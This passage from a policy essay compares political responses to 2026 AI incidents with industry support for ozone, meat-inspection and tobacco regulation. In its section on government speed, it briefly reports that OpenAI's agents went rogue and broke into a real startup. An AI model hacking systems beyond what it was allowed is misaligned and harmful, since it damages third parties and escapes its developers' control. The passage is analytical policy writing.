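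The election may affect federal legislation mainly by changing who decides what the House votes on. On 13 September the Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, said that Congress could not rush AI legislation. Three days later, 107 Democrats asked him to cancel a recess and hold votes on AI safeguards, but he did not. Hakeem Jeffries, a Democrat, is due to replace him in January.

A Democratic House can pass a bill without Republican votes, but the bill would need at least four Republicans to reach the usual 60 votes in the Senate. If Trump vetoed it, an override would take two-thirds of both houses, which would require about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate even if every Democrat voted in favour. The election has therefore removed one obstacle to a federal law but is not enough to produce one.

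### Why alarm moved officials faster than Congress

The speed of each response depended heavily on how many people had to agree to it.

| Action | Who had to agree | Time after the event that prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| Directive against Anthropic | Commerce Department and White House | One day after Jassy's call |
| Testing order | The president, after talks between departments | About two months after Mythos |
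| Frontier safety law | Both houses of Congress and normally the president | None four and a half months after OpenAI's disclosure |

Existing export-control law permitted the directive but did not prompt it. If Commerce had needed a new statute to restrict Fable, the jailbreak would probably have led to hearings and draft bills, as the Hugging Face attack did.

Severity does not explain why the government took stronger action against Anthropic than against OpenAI. OpenAI's agents broke into a real company, whereas Amazon had reported only that someone might misuse Fable. After OpenAI's disclosure, the president's technology adviser monitored the situation, and House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) wrote to Altman asking for a briefing. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that OpenAI had announced the attack itself and promised to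 support a joint investigation. Officials believed that Anthropic had dismissed Amazon's warning, so the companies' conduct may have mattered more than the harm.

The developers' September calls for a slowdown had even less effect on legislation. The House had only one week left before its election break, as WLRN reported, and Trump dismissed the calls within two days. Congress did not vote that week despite public alarm, support from leading developers and a finished bill.

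## What do other industries show?

Historians and economists have studied three older cases in which companies supported rules they might have been expected to fight. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, the US Meat Inspection Act of 1906 put federal inspectors in meatpacking plants, and a 2009 US law gave the Food and Drug Administration power to regulate tobacco. In each case, pressure from outside the industry best explains when the rule appeared, while companies had more influence over what it required.

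### DuPont and the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap and non-toxic, and manufacturers used them in refrigerators, spray cans, insulating foam and electronics factories. The American company DuPont made about a quarter of the world's supply. In 1974 two chemists proposed that CFCs release chlorine high in the atmosphere, where it destroys the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light.

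| Date | Science | Regulation | DuPont |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974–79 | Chemists propose that CFCs destroy ozone | US bans most CFC spray cans in 1978 | Opposes rules; studies substitutes |
| 1980–84 | Forecasts of ozone loss fall | Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposes wider limits but does not adopt them | Organises opposition; stops work on substitutes |
| 1985 to mid-1986 | British scientists report a "hole" in the ozone over Antarctica | Court sets the EPA a deadline | Reviews the science |
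| September 1986 | Cause of the hole still disputed | Treaty talks under way | Supports a worldwide limit |
| September 1987 | | Montreal Protocol requires a 50% cut by 1998 | Supports the treaty |
| March 1988 | NASA panel reports ozone loss over the northern hemisphere | | Announces it will stop making CFCs |
| June 1990 | | Governments agree in London to end production by 2000 | Speeds up the launch of substitutes |

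DuPont could have afforded to give up CFCs at any time. They brought in about $600 million a year, only 2% of its sales, according to Smith (1998). Yet the company resisted wider regulation for more than a decade, so its ability to afford the loss does not explain why it changed its position in 1986.

Profit is a more plausible explanation. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) argues that DuPont's economic interests, along with the ozone hole and the threat of US regulation, helped shape the treaty. The spray-can ban had left American producers with too much capacity, and inflation-adjusted CFC prices had been flat for over a decade. DuPont expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, and few companies had the skill to make them. Customers could afford the increase because the chemical was a small part of a refrigerator's cost. If a refrigerator contained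 $2 worth of CFCs, paying ten times as much for the chemical would add only $18.

But DuPont had much the same opportunity in 1980. Dialogue Earth reports that the company patented a process that year for making HFC-134a, which became the leading substitute for CFCs. DuPont still helped found a trade association to fight the EPA's proposal to limit CFCs, which suggests that the prospect of selling substitutes was not enough to win its support.

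The threat of regulation had grown by 1986. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, had sued the EPA in November 1984 for failing to act on its own warnings about CFCs. In May 1986 a court gave the agency until November 1987 to make a final decision. The court order allowed the agency to decide against regulating, but in June 1987 the State Department lawyers Colson and Kennedy concluded in *Evaluation of Litigation Risks in Relation to Government Decisions* (1987) that the courts would not uphold such a decision.

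That memo came after DuPont changed its position, so it cannot have influenced the change. But Maxwell and Briscoe report that the environmental manager of DuPont's CFC division already believed in 1986 that strict US rules were inevitable unless the industry acted. NRDC's *Clean Air Warrior* adds that American companies stood to lose business if they alone had to stop using CFCs. NRDC has an interest in crediting its own lawsuit, but DuPont did prefer a treaty that also bound its European rivals, as the two-developer game predicts. DuPont began to support a treaty once it expected some kind of rule.

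Haas (1992), in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, gives more credit to a network of atmospheric scientists and officials who persuaded the US government and DuPont to act. The network and the legal threat could both have mattered, since the EPA needed scientific evidence to justify a rule. But in September 1986 DuPont still maintained that measurements showed no lasting change in global ozone over 20 years. It supported a limit because CFC use was growing again and nobody could say how much growth was safe.

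### Did the treaty create the substitutes?

The profit explanation assumes that DuPont had substitutes to sell. *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements* (Dugoua, 2021) tested the opposite explanation, that the treaty caused companies to develop them. The study compared the number of US patents that mentioned any of 14 possible substitutes with the number that mentioned chemicals with similar industrial uses but no connection with ozone.

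Before the treaty, the average substitute appeared in 5.4 patents a year. From 1988 to 1992, it appeared in about 21 more a year than expected from the comparison chemicals, an increase of almost 400%. A second method, which compared the 14 substitutes as a group with a weighted mix of other chemicals that had followed a similar path before the treaty, gave an increase of about 135%. Both estimates are large, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

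Dugoua found that patents on substitutes rose gradually after countries signed the treaty. If companies had developed substitutes in secret and waited for a treaty to make them valuable, they should have rushed to file immediately, before a competitor could. DuPont and another American producer, Allied, did file some influential patents within weeks, which suggests that they had a head start on part of the technology. Patents also rose for substitutes used only in industrial processes that consumers never saw, so consumer pressure probably did not cause the increase.

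These estimates include the effects of the national laws and stricter amendments that followed the treaty. NASA's findings of March 1988 may also have contributed to the rise in patents, which became statistically significant only in 1989. The study is therefore better evidence that the whole period of regulation encouraged innovation than that signing the treaty in 1987 did so alone.

DuPont's research spending supports Dugoua's account, although sources disagree about the amounts. Smith reports that DuPont spent $3 million to $4 million a year on substitutes in the 1970s, or at most $20 million over five years. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, gives about $70 million for the second half of that decade. But Smith finds no spending in the early 1980s and a serious effort only from 1988, when Falkner puts the budget at more than $30 million.

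The two explanations are easier to reconcile if we distinguish knowing about a substitute from having one ready to sell. DuPont wrote in its 1986 statement that it had identified alternatives by 1980, but that neither the market nor regulators had given it a reason to commercialise them. It said it would need about five years to do so with the right incentives. Maxwell and Briscoe likewise accept that a market for the more expensive chemicals depended on government intervention. The hope of profit could make DuPont support a rule, but DuPont could profit only if governments were prepared to adopt one.

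### What moved the treaty, and what shaped it

New scientific findings best explain the timing of DuPont's decision to stop making CFCs. On 4 March 1988, its chairman told three senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. NASA's panel reported its findings on 15 March, and on 24 March DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. The Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killer* reported that the company gave no date for doing so. DuPont's wealth and its substitutes could hardly have changed in those 20 days. Maxwell and Briscoe add that the company had already decided in 1986 that its future lay in substitutes, which explains how it could act so quickly.

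DuPont's support was not enough to produce the Montreal Protocol. Richard Benedick, the chief US negotiator, recalled that the outcome was uncertain until the last minute and that President Reagan unexpectedly overruled opponents in his own administration. Scientific alarm and the threat of US regulation are therefore the most likely drivers of the treaty, and the prospect of workable substitutes probably only permitted it. American industry had blocked the EPA's 1980 proposal, and it might have blocked or delayed a treaty too if it had expected to lose the whole business.

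Producers had more influence over the treaty's contents. The EPA wanted to end CFC production within about ten years and DuPont preferred 20 to 30, while the treaty required only a 50% cut. It did not restrict HCFCs, less harmful substitutes that producers planned to sell. But DuPont could not control what happened after the treaty. Congress taxed the extra profits from scarce CFCs and limited HCFCs in 1990. Electronics companies found ways to clean circuit boards without DuPont's chemicals, and Falkner reports that worldwide use of the CFC they had relied on fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992.

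Dugoua explains how a modest treaty could lead to a ban. In the study's model, what companies learn from each cut in pollution makes the next cut cheaper. If each unit of reduction lowers the cost of the next by 10%, a cost of $100 falls to about $59 after five units, and governments may accept a target they once rejected as too expensive. The Protocol has since halted 99% of world production of ozone-depleting chemicals, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018).

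AI audits could become cheaper in the same way as auditors gain experience, but delays would not.

### Meat inspection in 1906

Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle*, published in February 1906, described filthy conditions in Chicago's meatpacking plants. President Theodore Roosevelt sent two investigators, who confirmed much of what Sinclair had written about hygiene. Senator Albert Beveridge introduced an inspection bill in May, and Roosevelt signed the Meat Inspection Act on 30 June.

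The historian Gabriel Kolko argued in *The Triumph of Conservatism* (1963) that the largest meatpackers wanted federal inspection because they needed it to sell abroad and expected it to burden smaller competitors. Several European countries banned American pork around 1880, citing the risk of parasites. Congress responded with inspection laws in 1890 and 1891, which served mainly to reassure foreign buyers.

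The export interest therefore explains the earlier laws better than the 1906 one. The packers depended on foreign customers throughout the 1890s, but Congress extended inspection to processed meat and plant hygiene only after the scandal. The scandal also gave the packers a stronger reason to accept inspection, because sales fell and a government stamp could help win customers back. Public alarm drove the 1906 law, and the existing corps of federal inspectors allowed Congress to pass it within weeks.

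The packers' influence is clearest in who paid for inspection. Beveridge's bill would have charged them a fee for each animal and required a date on canned meat. The packers fought both provisions, and their allies in the House removed them. Taxpayers paid $3 million a year for inspection instead. The largest packers could easily have afforded the fee, so inability to pay does not explain its removal.

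Free inspection fits poorly with the theory of raising rivals' costs, because it also spared smaller packers the fee. They still had to pay for cleaner plants, which probably cost them more per animal than it cost large packers, but those that sold only within one state were exempt. Public funding may have been necessary to get the bill through the House, but this is uncertain because the Senate had already approved the version with the fee.

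### Tobacco in 2009

In 2000 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress had not given the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authority over cigarettes. Philip Morris, which made Marlboro, soon began to support a law that would give the FDA that authority. Its main rivals, Reynolds and Lorillard, opposed the law.

Philip Morris sold about half of all cigarettes in the United States, so it had the most to gain from keeping the market as it was. Limits on advertising make it harder for a smaller brand to win over Marlboro smokers. The law also made it easier to keep selling products already on the market in February 2007 than to introduce new ones. Rivals called the bill the "Marlboro Monopoly Act".

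Patricia McDaniel and Ruth Malone, who studied the company's internal documents for a 2005 article in *Tobacco Control*, found that it also hoped regulation would make it look responsible and improve its position in lawsuits. These motives are compatible with a wish to protect Marlboro, and the documents do not show how much each one mattered.

The change of government and the long campaign by health groups explain the law's timing better than Philip Morris's support does, since the company had supported regulation for most of the decade. The Senate approved a version in 2004, but it failed in negotiations with the House, and the Bush administration opposed another in 2008. President Obama signed the law in June 2009, after Democrats had won the presidency and both houses of Congress.

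The company's support may have been a permissive condition, since it gave legislators from tobacco states a reason to compromise. But the Senate passed the final bill by 79 votes to 17, so it might have passed anyway. The company's influence on the contents is easier to see, because it negotiated the text with a leading health group. The law let the FDA set standards for cigarettes but not ban them or require the removal of all nicotine.

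Philip Morris still had about half of the cigarette market ten years later, but it had held about the same share for years before the law. Its stable share is therefore weak evidence that the law protected it from competition, as its rivals had feared. Reynolds bought Lorillard in 2015, which also makes the law's effect on competition harder to isolate. Some of the strongest new competition came from e-cigarettes, which the FDA did not begin to regulate as tobacco products until 2016.

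### Where the comparison with frontier AI fails

All three cases ended in a law, so they provide little evidence of how often industry supports regulation and no law follows. They also differ from frontier AI in ways that affect what each explanation predicts.

**No substitute product removes the risk for frontier AI.** DuPont could sell refrigerants that destroyed less ozone than CFCs. A frontier developer has no equivalent, because a model that can find software flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers. Filters and restricted access reduce the danger but leave the capability in place. A ban on CFCs created a market for DuPont's next product, whereas a ban on a dangerous model would mostly just reduce its developer's sales. AI developers therefore have a much weaker profit motive to accept a ban than DuPont did, though profit could still lead them to support audits that reassure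 customers, as inspection did for the meatpackers.

AI's most serious harms are also harder to measure. Scientists could measure ozone from the ground and from aircraft, and by March 1988 they had estimated a 2.3% decline since 1969. Negotiators could set limits in tonnes and check them against production and trade records. AI incidents such as the Hugging Face attack are well documented, but nobody can measure the chance of a catastrophe in the same way. Developers also disagree about how to measure a model's capability, as OpenAI and Anthropic did over loss. A developer that doubts the danger can therefore hold out longer than DuPont did after NASA's report.

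Finally, AI capabilities change within months. The first warning about CFCs came thirteen years before the Montreal Protocol, which then gave companies more than a decade to halve production. The chemicals stayed the same, so a limit written in 1987 still applied to the right substances in 1998. In July 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 widely and Illinois approved audits that do not begin until 2028. OpenAI released the more advanced GPT-6.2 Astra that November. If legislators start with a weak rule and plan to tighten it later, as governments did with CFCs, the models they had in mind may be obsolete by then.
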